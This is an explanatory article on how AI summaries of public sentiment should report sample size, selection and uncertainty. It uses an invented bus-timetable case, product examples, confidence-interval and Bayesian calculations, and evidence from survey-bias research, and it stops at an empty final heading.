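# How AI systems should convey sample size when summarizing public sentiment

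## What an AI summary of public sentiment rests on

A sentiment summary is a short AI-written text that reports what a group of people think or feel, based on their reviews, comments or posts. Online shops, app stores and social networks publish them. Amazon says its review summaries get hundreds of millions of views a week, and it places each one directly above the reviews, so shoppers see it first. How far readers can rely on a summary depends on how many reactions it draws on, how the system obtained them, and whom the summary claims to describe.

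In an invented case, a transport company with 200,000 passengers changes its timetable, and 300 passengers post about the change, once each. An AI system reads 12 of the posts to compile a digest. Nine are angry, and the system writes in the digest that "passengers are furious."

A sentence's target population is the people it is about. For "Passengers are furious," that means all 200,000 passengers, since nothing in the sentence narrows the word. The sample is the set of reactions the system used. Its size, written n, is 12 rather than 300, because the other 288 posts had no influence on the text. A denominator is the total that a count is compared with. Nine angry posts are 75 percent of the 12 read, 3 percent of the 300 posts, and equal to 0.0045 percent of all passengers. The last two figures are only minimums, because nobody counted the angry posts among the other 288. "Passengers are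 furious" gives no denominator, so readers have to supply their own.

### From the public to the sentence

Those three words reach the reader after several rounds of selection. Few of the 200,000 passengers say anything, and the 300 chose to speak up rather than being picked at random. Statisticians call this self-selection, and people with strong feelings are more likely to do it. Software then collects posts, perhaps from one platform, under one hashtag, over a few days, which unintentionally leaves out passengers who complained elsewhere. The model may read only some of the collected posts, and the rule for choosing them, such as popularity or recency, also shapes the result.

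Next, the system groups the posts. It may put a complaint about a canceled early bus and a complaint about the tiny print on the new timetable together under "anger at the change". Finally, it writes the summary sentence, which leaves out both counts, the nine and the 12, as well as the three posts that were not angry.

Apple has described these steps for its widely used App Store review summaries, which reached the public in March 2025, according to AppleInsider's *Apple explains how App Store reviews are summarized with AI*. Only people who downloaded an app through the store can review it. Before any language model processes the reviews, Apple filters out those that contain spam, profanity or fraud. The profanity filter matters for measuring anger because it excludes customers who are angry enough to swear in their reviews.

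A language model that Apple adapted for the task then breaks each remaining review into "insights", statements that each express one sentiment about one aspect of the app. "Love the maps, but it crashes every day" would yield two insights. From this point the system works with insights, and a long review can supply more of them than a short one.

A second model names the topic of each insight without using a fixed list, so other software then merges topics that mean the same thing. The system also classifies each topic as being about the app itself or about something outside it, such as the quality of food ordered through a delivery app, and gives outside topics low priority. The summary can therefore leave out a widespread complaint because it isn't about the app.

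The system chooses topics mainly by popularity, but also by balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. It then picks representative insights that are consistent with the app's overall star rating. This check is useful because people can rate an app without writing a review, so the rating ties the text to a wider group than the reviewers. A third model turns the chosen insights into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters, or about 50 words at most. Apple trained this model first on summaries written by human experts, then on pairs consisting of the model's own draft and a human editor's improved version.

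Ranking topics by popularity requires some kind of count, so halfway through the process the system has a rough measure of how common each opinion is among the reviews. Apple describes no step that passes this measure to the model that writes the summary, and 300 characters leave little room for it anyway. The quality checks may not catch the loss either. Human raters judged thousands of sample summaries for safety, groundedness, composition and helpfulness. A rater could object to a wrong proportion only under groundedness, which Apple defines as whether a summary faithfully represents the input reviews, and would have to know the right proportion to do so.

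### What products show their readers

App Store users learn very little about how many reviews a summary is based on. Apple's *About Ratings and Reviews* says the summaries highlight the "most common" feedback and are available for apps with "enough reviews". MacRumors' *iOS 18.4 to Include AI-Generated Review Summaries in App Store* (2025) pointed out that Apple had not specified the threshold. Apple's guidance for developers, *Ratings, reviews, and responses*, also uses the phrase "enough reviews" and adds that summaries refresh at least once a week. A user who sees a summary can infer only that the number of reviews is above some minimum.

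Amazon gives more information to shoppers who tap. Its summary, a paragraph headed "Customers say", draws on written reviews from verified purchases. Amazon requires that "multiple customers" share an opinion before the system includes it, which could mean as few as two. Buyers have been able to leave a star rating without text since 2019, according to Amazon's launch announcement, and the summary can't draw on those ratings. In the feature's first months, the paragraph ended with a label that gave the source but not the number of reviews: "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews", as reproduced in Digital Trends' *Amazon expands use of generative AI to summarize product reviews*.

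A row of product features, such as picture quality or ease of installation, appears under the paragraph. A green check mark means that most mentions of the feature are positive, an orange minus that most are negative, and gray that neither side has a majority. Tapping a feature shows how many times customers mentioned it, the number of positive and negative reviews, and snippets from them. This gives shoppers a count and a denominator, but the denominator includes only customers who mentioned the feature, which leaves out, for example, buyers whose television remote worked and who never thought to mention it.

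Reddit Reviews, a feature that turns users' conversations about roughly 10,000 products into review pages, shows the split between positive, negative and mixed comments on the first screen. The split appears in a chart alongside the summary, under the heading "what people are saying". Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit tests AI-compiled product reviews*, still calls the feature a test, but according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Is Turning User Conversations Into AI-Powered Product Reviews* (2026), it rolls out to all US users in November 2026 after tests that began in February. The page also links to the original conversations, and businesses cannot pay to have a product featured, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews*. Readers who doubt the summary can browse all the comments about a product.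 However, the chart counts comments, and one person in a long argument can write a dozen of them. The timetable case avoids this problem only because each passenger posted once.

Product Hunt, a site where people review software and online services, uses a plainer design. Its page about Reddit has an AI summary a few lines below the words "Based on 50 reviews". That figure belongs to the star rating and may not be the number of reviews the model read, but it gives readers a quick sense of scale. The summary opens with "Reviewers see Reddit as", which limits the claim to the sample, but the next sentence switches to "people".

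Readers of trending-topic summaries get less information about the sources. The Chinese social network Weibo introduced such summaries in 2024 and said they came from users' posts. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, a study of 2,421 trending hashtags from November 2024, found that each summary came from a small set of "reference posts". The researchers collected 22,172 reference posts and, for the same hashtags over seven-day windows, 644,485 posts in all. That is an average of about nine reference posts for every 266 posts, or 3.4 percent, close to the invented digest's 12 out of 300. The researchers also observed that the reference posts tended to come from influential accounts, such as those with many followers or verified institutions. Weibo's description was accurate, but it would have given most readers the wrong idea of how many posts were used and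 how they were chosen.

On X, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote the equivalent summaries. When the feature launched in 2024, a notice described each text as "a summary of posts on X" that might change, and warned that Grok can make mistakes, according to Geek News Central's *X Launches Stories Delivering News Summarized by Grok AI* (2024). The notice did not give the number of posts, so readers could not tell from it whether a summary covered 40 posts or 40,000. Musk said that Grok sometimes analyzed "tens of thousands" of posts for a single summary, as The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* reported. In early 2025, the journalism magazine CJR described the summaries as based on popular posts. Both accounts may be right. The topics are also selected, since X by default tailors its list of trends to each user's location, interests and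 followed accounts.

Chatbots make disclosure harder because the sample can change with every question. Amazon suggests that shoppers ask its assistant, "What do customers say?" That assistant was Rufus until May 2026, when Alexa for Shopping replaced it. More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Amazon describes the tap-through counts as part of the written highlights and mentions none for the assistant's answer. Grok can draw on X posts when it answers questions. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute tried to work out which posts it cited in answers about the 2025 German election, but found no pattern in whether they were popular, according to CJR's summary of her findings. A fixed label can't describe such a sample in advance, so the answer itself would have to include the sample size.

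Many news digests are a step further from the public because they condense articles. If a reporter reads 12 posts and writes that passengers are furious, a digest of the article rests on the same 12 posts. It may also omit the reporter's explanation of where the posts came from.

### Invention, misreported shares and stretched samples

A digest of the 12 timetable posts might invent an opinion, such as reporting that passengers object to higher fares when none of the posts mentions fares. Readers can find this error by comparing the digest with the posts. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) measured a similar kind of error in 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles, made with Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In an average summary, the article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent.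 Contradictions were therefore fairly rare, but short, conflicting posts may be harder to summarize than a single coherent article. The audit checked each summary only against its article, so a sentence that faithfully repeated a reporter's exaggerated claim about public anger would have counted as accurate.

A digest can also misreport an opinion's share of the sample. "Almost everyone who posted about the change is furious" overstates the anger even among the 12 posts, since three of them were not angry. A digest that gave those three posts as much room as the nine angry ones would understate the anger by suggesting an even split. Apple's balance criterion could have that effect whenever it gives a rare opinion the same prominence as a common one. Checking statements one at a time will not expose these errors, because each statement may be based on a real post. Someone has to count the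 posts expressing each opinion and compare the totals with the digest. The Weibo researchers made this kind of comparison using sentiment scores and found that the summaries were more positive than the posts.

"Passengers are furious" has a different fault. It generalizes from the sample to the public. Most of the posts the system read were angry, and a digest could have reported exactly that. A rater who had the 12 posts and applied a test like Apple's groundedness might well approve the sentence, since the posts do support the anger in it, though not the claim about passengers in general. The system never read the views of the other 199,988 people, and rereading the 12 posts cannot reveal them. Taken at face value, those posts are compatible with any number of angry passengers from nine to 199,997.

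Inflated shares and stretched samples both produce overclaimed consensus, in which a summary implies wider or firmer agreement than its evidence supports. This is harder to spot than an invented opinion because somebody did post the opinion. An accurate count of the sample is enough to correct an inflated share, but correcting a stretched sample also requires the difficult step of working out what 12 or 300 reactions can show about 200,000 people.

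## How much a given number of reactions can show

Suppose that the 12 posts behind "passengers are furious" came from 12 passengers chosen at random from all 200,000, and that the system read every post correctly. The only source of error would then be chance in which passengers were picked. Real posters select themselves, which adds errors that no formula for random samples covers. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a margin of sampling error applies only where each participant had a known, non-zero chance of selection, which rules out opt-in online surveys. The figures below are therefore a best case for 12 or 1,200 posts.

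### Sampling error and the Wilson interval

Even a random sample can misrepresent the public. If exactly half of all passengers were angry, a random sample of 12 would include nine or more angry ones about 7 percent of the time. Sampling error is this chance difference between a sample and its population. Pollsters report its likely size as a margin of error, which *How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) describes as "wiggle room".

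For a share such as 9 out of 12, a good way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With p for the share in the sample, n for the sample size, and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The formula's interval contains every possible true share that fits the sample. If half of all passengers were angry, the angry share in random samples of 12 would have a standard deviation (the typical size of its chance variation) of 14.4 percentage points. The observed 75 percent is 25 points from half, or 1.73 standard deviations. That is within the limit of 1.96, so the interval includes 50 percent. If the true share were 40 percent, the observed result would be almost 2.5 standard deviations away, so the interval excludes 40 percent.

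For 9 angry posts out of 12, the formula gives 0.69 ± 0.22, or about 47 to 91 percent. For 900 out of 1,200, it gives about 72 to 77 percent. In both samples, 75 percent of the posts are angry, but only the larger sample securely supports "most passengers are angry", if "most" means more than half. With a hundred times as many posts, the interval is only about nine times narrower, because sampling error is roughly proportional to 1/√n. For the same reason, doubling a poll from 1,000 to 2,000 people reduces the margin of error by only about one percentage point, according to AAPOR.

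The formula doesn't include the number of passengers. Twelve random posts are as informative about two million passengers as about 200,000, so it is a mistake to dismiss a sample for being a tiny fraction of the public. Population size matters only when the sample makes up a large part of it. For example, a system that read all 300 posts about the timetable and described only those posts would have no sampling error.

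Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 9 out of 12 it runs from 50.5 to 99.5 percent, so a system that used it would conclude, only because of the formula, that a majority was angry. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that the textbook interval's chance of containing the true share is often well below the stated 95 percent. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a close relative, for samples of 40 or fewer.

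*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found the same weakness in simulated AI test results, where each answer is right or wrong just as each post here is angry or not. With 100 answers, textbook intervals contained the true share 92.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 95, and smaller samples did worse. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95 percent. The two methods differ most when all the posts agree. If all 12 posts were angry, the textbook interval would shrink to exactly 100 percent, showing no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 76 to 100 percent.

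### The probability that a majority is angry

If researchers drew many random samples and computed a 95 percent confidence interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true share. This doesn't mean that the true share has a 95 percent chance of lying inside any particular interval. Working out how likely it is that most passengers are angry requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (how plausible each possible share was before anyone read the posts) and updates it with the data.

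The usual neutral choice is a uniform prior, under which every share of angry passengers from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. Statisticians write it as Beta(1,1). Each angry post adds one to the first number and each other post adds one to the second, so nine angry posts and three others give the curve Beta(10,4). Under that curve, the probability that half or fewer of the passengers are angry equals the chance of at least 10 heads in 13 tosses of a fair coin, which is 378/8,192, or 4.6 percent. The probability of an angry majority is therefore about 95 percent.

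This is consistent with an interval that reaches down to 47 percent, because that interval allows for error in both directions, while the question of a majority concerns only the low side. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent of the probability beyond each end. Since 4.6 percent of the probability lies at or below half, the lower end falls below half. The interval from Beta(10,4) runs from 46 to 91 percent, almost the same as Wilson's. Putting the whole 5 percent on the low side raises the lower limit to about 50.5 percent.

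So a summary that reports the size of the angry group should give the range, from just under half of passengers to about nine in ten. If it reports only whether a majority is angry, it may say that most passengers are *probably* angry. Neither calculation supports dropping the "probably". A system that did so 1,000 times on evidence of this strength would be wrong about 46 times, even with perfectly random samples and a suitable prior.

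The prior also matters at this sample size. Suppose earlier timetable changes had angered about half of passengers, and an analyst gave that experience the weight of 20 posts, 10 of them angry. The prior would then be Beta(10,10). Updating it with the same 12 posts would give Beta(19,13), and the probability of an angry majority would drop to 86 percent. With 900 angry posts out of 1,200, an angry majority is practically certain under either prior.

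### Opinions that few posts mention, or none

Small samples are much better at showing that an opinion exists than at showing how common it is. One sincere post from an angry passenger shows that at least one of the 200,000 passengers is angry, whatever the others think.

Small samples also capture common opinions fairly reliably. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) cites a calculation that a theme one person in five would raise has a 95 percent chance of coming up at least once in 14 interviews. In 12 posts, the chance is 93 percent. A theme that one passenger in 20 would raise has a 46 percent chance of appearing in 12 posts, so a digest of that size is more likely than not to miss it.

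How much each person says also matters. In 28 sets of interviews on topics ranging from fruits to the traits of a good leader, Weller and colleagues found that 10 people produced 95 percent of the most prominent ideas when each listed everything they could think of, but only 53 percent when each gave three answers. Online posts are probably closer to the three-answer case, since someone who posts about a canceled bus seldom lists their other complaints about the service.

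When no post mentions a problem, the sample can only set an upper limit on how common it is. Suppose none of the 12 posts mentions wheelchair access. If a share q of passengers would raise the subject, the chance that 12 random posts all omit it is (1 − q)¹². This chance falls to 5 percent when q is about 22 percent, which is the largest share still reasonably compatible with no mentions. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, or 25 percent here. The approximation is rough for such a small sample, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) states it for samples of more than 30. With 300 random posts and no mention, the limit is 1 percent.

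So if 12 posts contain no complaints about wheelchair access, there could still be about 44,000 passengers who would complain about it. With 300 such posts, there could still be about 2,000. Neither sample proves that "no one is complaining about access", and saying so on the basis of 12 posts would be reckless.

Medical researchers use the rule to estimate how high the risk of a side effect could be when nobody has seen it yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Under the rule, the risk could still be as high as 1.8 percent, 12 times the known risk of the older agent, so 167 patients were too few to show that the new agent was as safe as the old one.

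They also warn against treating the upper limit as an estimate. When they used a prior based on the older agent, the 95 percent limit dropped to 0.11 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes a similar point about drug regulation, where the rule can overstate the frequency of unobserved side effects. A summary writer should therefore not report 12 posts that don't mention access problems as "up to a quarter of passengers may have access problems".

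A trial records whether each patient had a reaction, but a passenger who posts about the early bus hasn't said whether wheelchair access is a problem. *Missing data as data* illustrates this distinction with burglaries. If nearly everyone in a city reports having had no burglary, that is much better evidence that burglaries are rare than if most people stay silent. Applied to posts, the rule of three limits only the share of passengers who would bring up a problem unprompted, and the share who have the problem could be far larger.

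### How many reactions a claim needs

Whether a summary can safely say "most" depends on how the reactions split as well as how many there are, so setting a minimum number is only a partial safeguard. Apple has a minimum for its review summaries but doesn't publish it. Shopify's *App review summaries* (2023) gave the requirements at launch as at least 100 reviews and a rating of 4.0. If 75 of 100 random reviewers praised an app, the Wilson interval would run from 66 to 82 percent, which supports "most." If only 55 praised it, the interval would run from 45 to 64 percent, so the true share could be less than half.

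Statisticians have struggled to set a minimum sample size even for the narrower question of when the textbook confidence interval is reliable. Brown and colleagues collected the conditions given in 11 popular textbooks, such as a sample of at least 50, and judged them defective. When the true share is half, the textbook interval works better with 17 observations than with 40. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming such a minimum.

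A better rule sets the required sample size according to the claim being made. The table shows random samples just large enough for the 95 percent interval to support each claim, taking "nearly all" to mean more than 90 percent.

| Claim about passengers | Result in the sample | Sample that just supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Some are angry | One angry post | 1 of 1 |
| Most are angry | 75 percent angry | 12 of 16 |
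| Most are angry | 60 percent angry | 60 of 100 |
| Most are angry | 55 percent angry | 220 of 400 |
| Nearly all are angry | No exceptions | 35 of 35 |
| Nearly all are angry | 95 percent angry | 133 of 140 |
| More are angry than last week | Rise from 70 to 75 percent | Just over 600 posts in each week |

It can take 16 posts or 400 to support the word "most", depending on how far the result is from half. A system can't know that distance before reading the posts, so it can't choose a sample size in advance that is sure to settle the question. For example, 12 angry posts out of 16 would support "most", but even if 75 percent of all passengers were angry, a random 16 would include at least 12 angry ones only 63 percent of the time. Even 12 angry posts out of 12 fall well short of supporting "nearly all", because the confidence interval starts at 76 percent.

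Steam, a store for computer games, has applied a version of this idea to its rankings. According to tornmandate's *Introducing SteamDB's new rating algorithm*, a game needs 50 reviews to benefit from a rating of at least 80 percent and 500 to benefit from one of at least 95 percent. Higher ratings thus require more evidence, but fixed thresholds have odd effects. A game with 48 positive reviews and one negative review would move up in the rankings after receiving 11 more negative ones, because it would then have 60 reviews and a rating of 80 percent. An interval avoids such jumps because it narrows gradually as reviews come in.

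Claims about change need the most data, since both weeks have sampling error. Suppose that 6 of 12 random posts were angry last week and 9 of 12 this week. The angry share of the sample rose from 50 to 75 percent, but these samples are too small to show that anger is growing. A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe combines the Wilson intervals of the two weeks into a range for the change. This week's share could be 28 points lower than observed and last week's 25 points higher. Squaring these distances, adding them and taking the square root gives 37 points, so the low end of the change is 25 − 37, or a fall of 12 points. The high end, calculated the same way from the opposite limits, is a rise of 54 points.

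Suppose 6 of 12 posts were angry last week and 9 of 12 are angry this week. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples compares Beta(10,4) with Beta(7,7) and gives an 89 percent probability that anger rose. That result supports saying "anger may have grown" and giving both counts. If the counts were 16 of 32 last week and 24 of 32 this week, the interval for the same increase would lie just above zero.

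Polls have the same difficulty, even with far larger samples. In an example from Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, each candidate's support has a margin of error of 3 points, but the change in one candidate's lead between two polls has a margin of 8. Two polls are almost always too few to measure a change in a race reliably, but a gradual rise across many polls can be good evidence even if each step is within the margin. Likewise, a weekly digest could report a trend over two months that it could not responsibly report after two weeks.

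Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms. HuffPost Pollster listed 590 national polls on the 2012 US presidential race, and Pew Research Center notes that about 30 of them should have missed the true figure by more than their margin of error by chance alone. Such outliers often get the most attention because they suggest a dramatic change. A system that scans thousands of products or topics each week and reports the largest swings in opinion will pick out many chance results, especially when samples are small.

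## Why many posts can still misrepresent the public

Suppose a system reads all 300 posts about the timetable instead of 12 and finds that 225 are angry, again 75 percent. The Wilson interval narrows to about 70 to 80 percent, but it accounts only for chance in a random draw. These 300 people chose to post, perhaps because they were angry, so the narrower interval isn't solid evidence that most of the 200,000 passengers are angry. The true share could be only 20 percent.

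### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the error of any sample, random or not, into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the angry share of the sample minus the angry share of the public. The fraction of the public who post is f, here 300 out of 200,000, or 0.0015. The standard deviation of the opinion across the public is σ. For a yes-or-no opinion held by a share p of people, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 when 20 percent are angry. The correlation between posting and being angry, across all 200,000 passengers, is ρ. It is close to zero if angry and calm passengers are equally likely to post.

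The error here is 55 percentage points. The square root is 25.8, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives 10.3, so ρ is 0.55 ÷ 10.3, or about 0.053. Researchers in many fields would dismiss a correlation this small, but it can't get much larger when so few people post. Even if all 300 posters were angry, ρ would be only 0.078.

Of the 40,000 angry passengers, 225 posted, or about one in 178. Of the 160,000 others, 75 posted, or about one in 2,133. Angry passengers were therefore 12 times as likely to post, although more than 99 percent of them posted nothing.

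The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand. In a large population, it is roughly σ² divided by the squared error, which gives 0.16 ÷ 0.3025, or about 0.5. A value below one means the company would do better to ask one passenger chosen at random. The resulting estimate would be either 0 or 100 percent, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 40 points, compared with the 55-point error from the 300 posts.

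The figure of 12 is an assumption. Nobody could work out the real figure by reading the posts, because a sample made up only of posters contains no direct information about how they differ from everyone else. The table shows what 225 angry posters out of 300 would mean under different assumptions.

| How likely angry passengers were to post, compared with others | Share of all passengers who are angry | Effective sample size |
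|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as likely | 67 percent | 32 |
| 2 times | 60 percent | 11 |
| 3 times | 50 percent | 4 |
| 6 times | 33 percent | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 20 percent | 0.5 |

If three-quarters of the people posting are angry, "Most passengers are angry" is true only if angry passengers were less than three times as likely to post as the rest. A summary writer who has only the posts cannot rule out a ratio of three or more.

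Reading more of the posts can even make the interval more misleading. In the row where exactly half of all passengers are angry, the interval from 12 posts (47 to 91 percent) happens to include the true figure, but the interval from 300 posts (70 to 80 percent) does not. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The extra posts narrow the interval without moving its center closer to the true figure.

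Population size also matters when selection isn't random, though it makes little difference to the accuracy of a random sample. The error then equals ρ × √(N − 1) standard errors of a random sample of the same size, where N is the population size. For the 300 posts, that is about 24 standard errors. If the company had ten times as many passengers and ten times as many posters, with the same correlation, the posts would still be 55 points off, but that would be 75 standard errors, so an analyst would be even more confident in the wrong answer.

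Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. He imagined combining all the polls into one sample of about 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters. From a large election survey, he estimated that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, the 2.3 million responses would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Their margin of error would be 5 points, compared with the 0.06 points the usual formula gives.

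A small difference in behavior is enough to cause this loss. In an evenly split electorate, it would arise if 0.95 percent of Trump supporters and 1.05 percent of other voters answered the polls. Differences in posting rates are probably much larger, because nobody asks people to post and they need a reason to do it.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers can rarely check a sample of opinions against the truth, because no one has a record of what everybody thinks. They can check surveys about vaccination, because US health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys of US adults. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 in each round, and an Axios-Ipsos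 poll about 1,000.

In May 2021, the Facebook survey estimated that 70 percent of adults had received at least one vaccine dose, while the official figure was 53 percent (Harvard, 2021). The Census Bureau's estimate was 14 points too high. The smallest survey's estimate was about 4 points too high, and its confidence intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was less than 10.

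Facebook invited a random selection of its active users to take the survey, which is a better way to sample people than collecting posts. But random selection couldn't correct for ways in which Facebook users, or those who chose to answer, differed from the public. Axios and Ipsos used a panel that Ipsos had recruited by mail from a list of postal addresses, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. In one round, only 21 respondents, about 1 percent, were these offline members, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point.

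Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the researchers examined also missed the official figure, so a small sample did not guarantee accuracy. In India, however, a large survey again did worse than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 percent, compared with 14 percent for one with 2,700.

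Biased data can misstate trends, although they are often defended on the grounds that a constant bias cancels out. In the vaccine surveys, the bias wasn't constant. The errors grew from a few points in January to much larger ones by May, so the two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues note that this can happen even if people's habits of responding stay the same, because the correlation between responding and being vaccinated changes as the vaccination rate does. A digest that reports growing anger based on one platform's posts has the same problem, and collecting more posts each week won't solve it.

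The surveys' very narrow error bars were correct for sampling error but covered no other kind. A statistician argued in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog discussion of the study, that the paradox disappears once error bars include the total error. That is true, but calculating the total error requires an outside benchmark such as the dose counts, which a company asking how passengers feel about a timetable seldom has.

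### Who posts, and what they leave out

A minority of users write much of what readers see. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 Morning Consult survey in which 33 percent of US social media users posted at least daily, and a Pew finding that the most active tenth of X users post more than five times a day. A system that samples posts rather than people will mostly pick up frequent posters.

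Frequent contributors can differ from the rest even when the whole group looks balanced. On X, Community Notes volunteers write and rate notes that add context to posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) inferred raters' political leanings from whose posts they tended to defend or attack. The raters as a group were fairly balanced, with a slight Democratic lean, but the most active raters, who supply a disproportionate share of the ratings, were also the most polarized.

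People whose views are moderate overall can still post strong opinions on particular topics. In the experiment behind *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), participants gave their overall political stance and their stance on particular topics. Some who called themselves moderate held firmer positions on a topic, and the researchers suggest that moderates may engage when an issue matters to them. Similarly, an easygoing passenger might post only about the one bus she needs to get to work, and readers couldn't tell from her profile that her post is unusual.

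Posts also omit the opinions that people keep to themselves. Mao Li's University of Michigan dissertation, *The Expressed Public* (2026), argues that social media captures the statements people choose to make public, which may differ from the opinions they hold. Li used language models to infer who was posting and what stance they took, assigned a confidence level to each inference, and then tested whether posters could represent members of the public who share their opinion. Li found that participation was selective and driven by events, and that platforms from Bluesky to Truth Social behaved as distinct publics.

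Li's distinction affects how to read a surge in complaints. If angry posts triple after a bus breaks down, there may be more angry passengers, or the breakdown may have prompted people who were already angry to post. Either way, "angry posts tripled this week" accurately describes what people expressed, but an AI system would need evidence about people who didn't post to claim that passengers are getting angrier.

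Sampling several communities on one platform may not make a summary much more representative of the public. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) found that a single stance dominated some political topics, while discussion of others, such as relations between the US and Canada, was more mixed. On the most polarized topics, it also found several separate subcommunities with the same stance. A system that sampled each of them might mistake their shared stance for agreement across different parts of the public.

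Posts may be better evidence of what people disagree about than of how many are on each side. *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure across social media* (Vendeville, 2026) found that social media users hold different attitudes from the general public, but that the two sets of attitudes have a similar underlying structure. If the same is true of the timetable, posts could help the company identify the main complaints even if they greatly exaggerated how many passengers shared them.

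Selection can favor praise too. Zhai and Ching (2026) collected data on 16,921 Amazon products for *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*. Among the products with ratings, the middle half had averages between 4.3 and 4.6 stars. Satisfied buyers may be more inclined to leave ratings, but people also tend to buy things they expect to like, and some sellers pay for five-star reviews. The averages alone don't show which of these explains the high ratings.

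Page owners can also choose which comments stay visible. In NTNU's *Why Social Media Data Don't Tell Us Very Much About Public Opinion*, the media researcher Melanie Magin points out that organizations such as political parties delete comments they dislike from their own pages, and outsiders can't tell which ones. If the transport company did this, a summary of the comments on its page could make passengers look content.

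### What weighting can repair

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, or counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose season-ticket holders are 30 percent of passengers but wrote 240 of the 300 posts. Of those 240 posts, 204 (85 percent) are angry, compared with 21 (35 percent) of the 60 posts from other passengers. Weighting each group by its share of passengers gives 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 35, or 50 percent. This is a much better estimate than the unweighted 75 percent, and the company could calculate it using only its ticket records if it knew which posters held season tickets.

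But the true share is 20 percent. Suppose this combines 34 percent of season-ticket holders and 14 percent of other passengers. In both groups, angry people were much more likely to post, and weighting by ticket type can't correct for that. Weighting removes the bias that comes from having the wrong mix of groups, but it removes the rest only if the people who post in each group think like those who don't.

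Weighting also increases chance error. Each post from a passenger without a season ticket now counts about nine times as much as one from a season-ticket holder, so the result depends heavily on 60 people. The chance error is now that of about 117 equally weighted posts. With the remaining 30-point bias included, the effective sample size is less than two. And weighting can't account for a group that didn't post at all.

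The vaccine surveys had the same problem. The Facebook survey weighted its responses by age and gender but not by education. People with no more than a high school education made up 21 percent of its weighted sample, compared with 39 percent of US adults. They were less likely to have been vaccinated, which explains part of the error. But the Census Bureau weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

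Bradley and colleagues then reweighted a March round of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey had. The reweighted estimate was about 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high in the same period. Because the weighting was similar, the difference came mainly from how the surveys had found their respondents.

Weighting posts from social media can work well under favorable conditions. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, collected posts on X that mentioned Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 election. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, infer each user's age, income, education, past vote and current choice. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each type of voter would vote, and weighted the results by how many such voters lived in each state. Their method of finding users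 favored people with strong political preferences, so they also corrected for this. Their estimates were about as accurate as those of FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined polls.

The electorate is unusually well documented. Cerina and Duch could divide it into 117,844 types of voter, defined by traits such as state, age, education and 2016 vote, and estimate the size of each. The election result then showed whether their method had worked. A transport company might know little about its passengers beyond their ticket types, and it will never have an official count of angry passengers to check its estimate against.

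The inferred traits can also be wrong. Cerina and Duch compared the model's labels with those of human workers and found that, in a typical sample of 1,000 users, the model would put about 590 more people in the top income bracket than the workers would. An AI system that guesses posters' traits and weights by them may therefore introduce new errors while appearing to correct old ones.

The same arithmetic also works in reverse. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) weights respondents to a national election survey by how often they visit or post on a platform, which approximates the political balance of what readers see there. Comparing that balance with the balance among all users shows how much of the difference comes from activity alone. A company that surveyed its passengers could make the same comparison by adding a question about posting.

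### Repeated voices and repeated text

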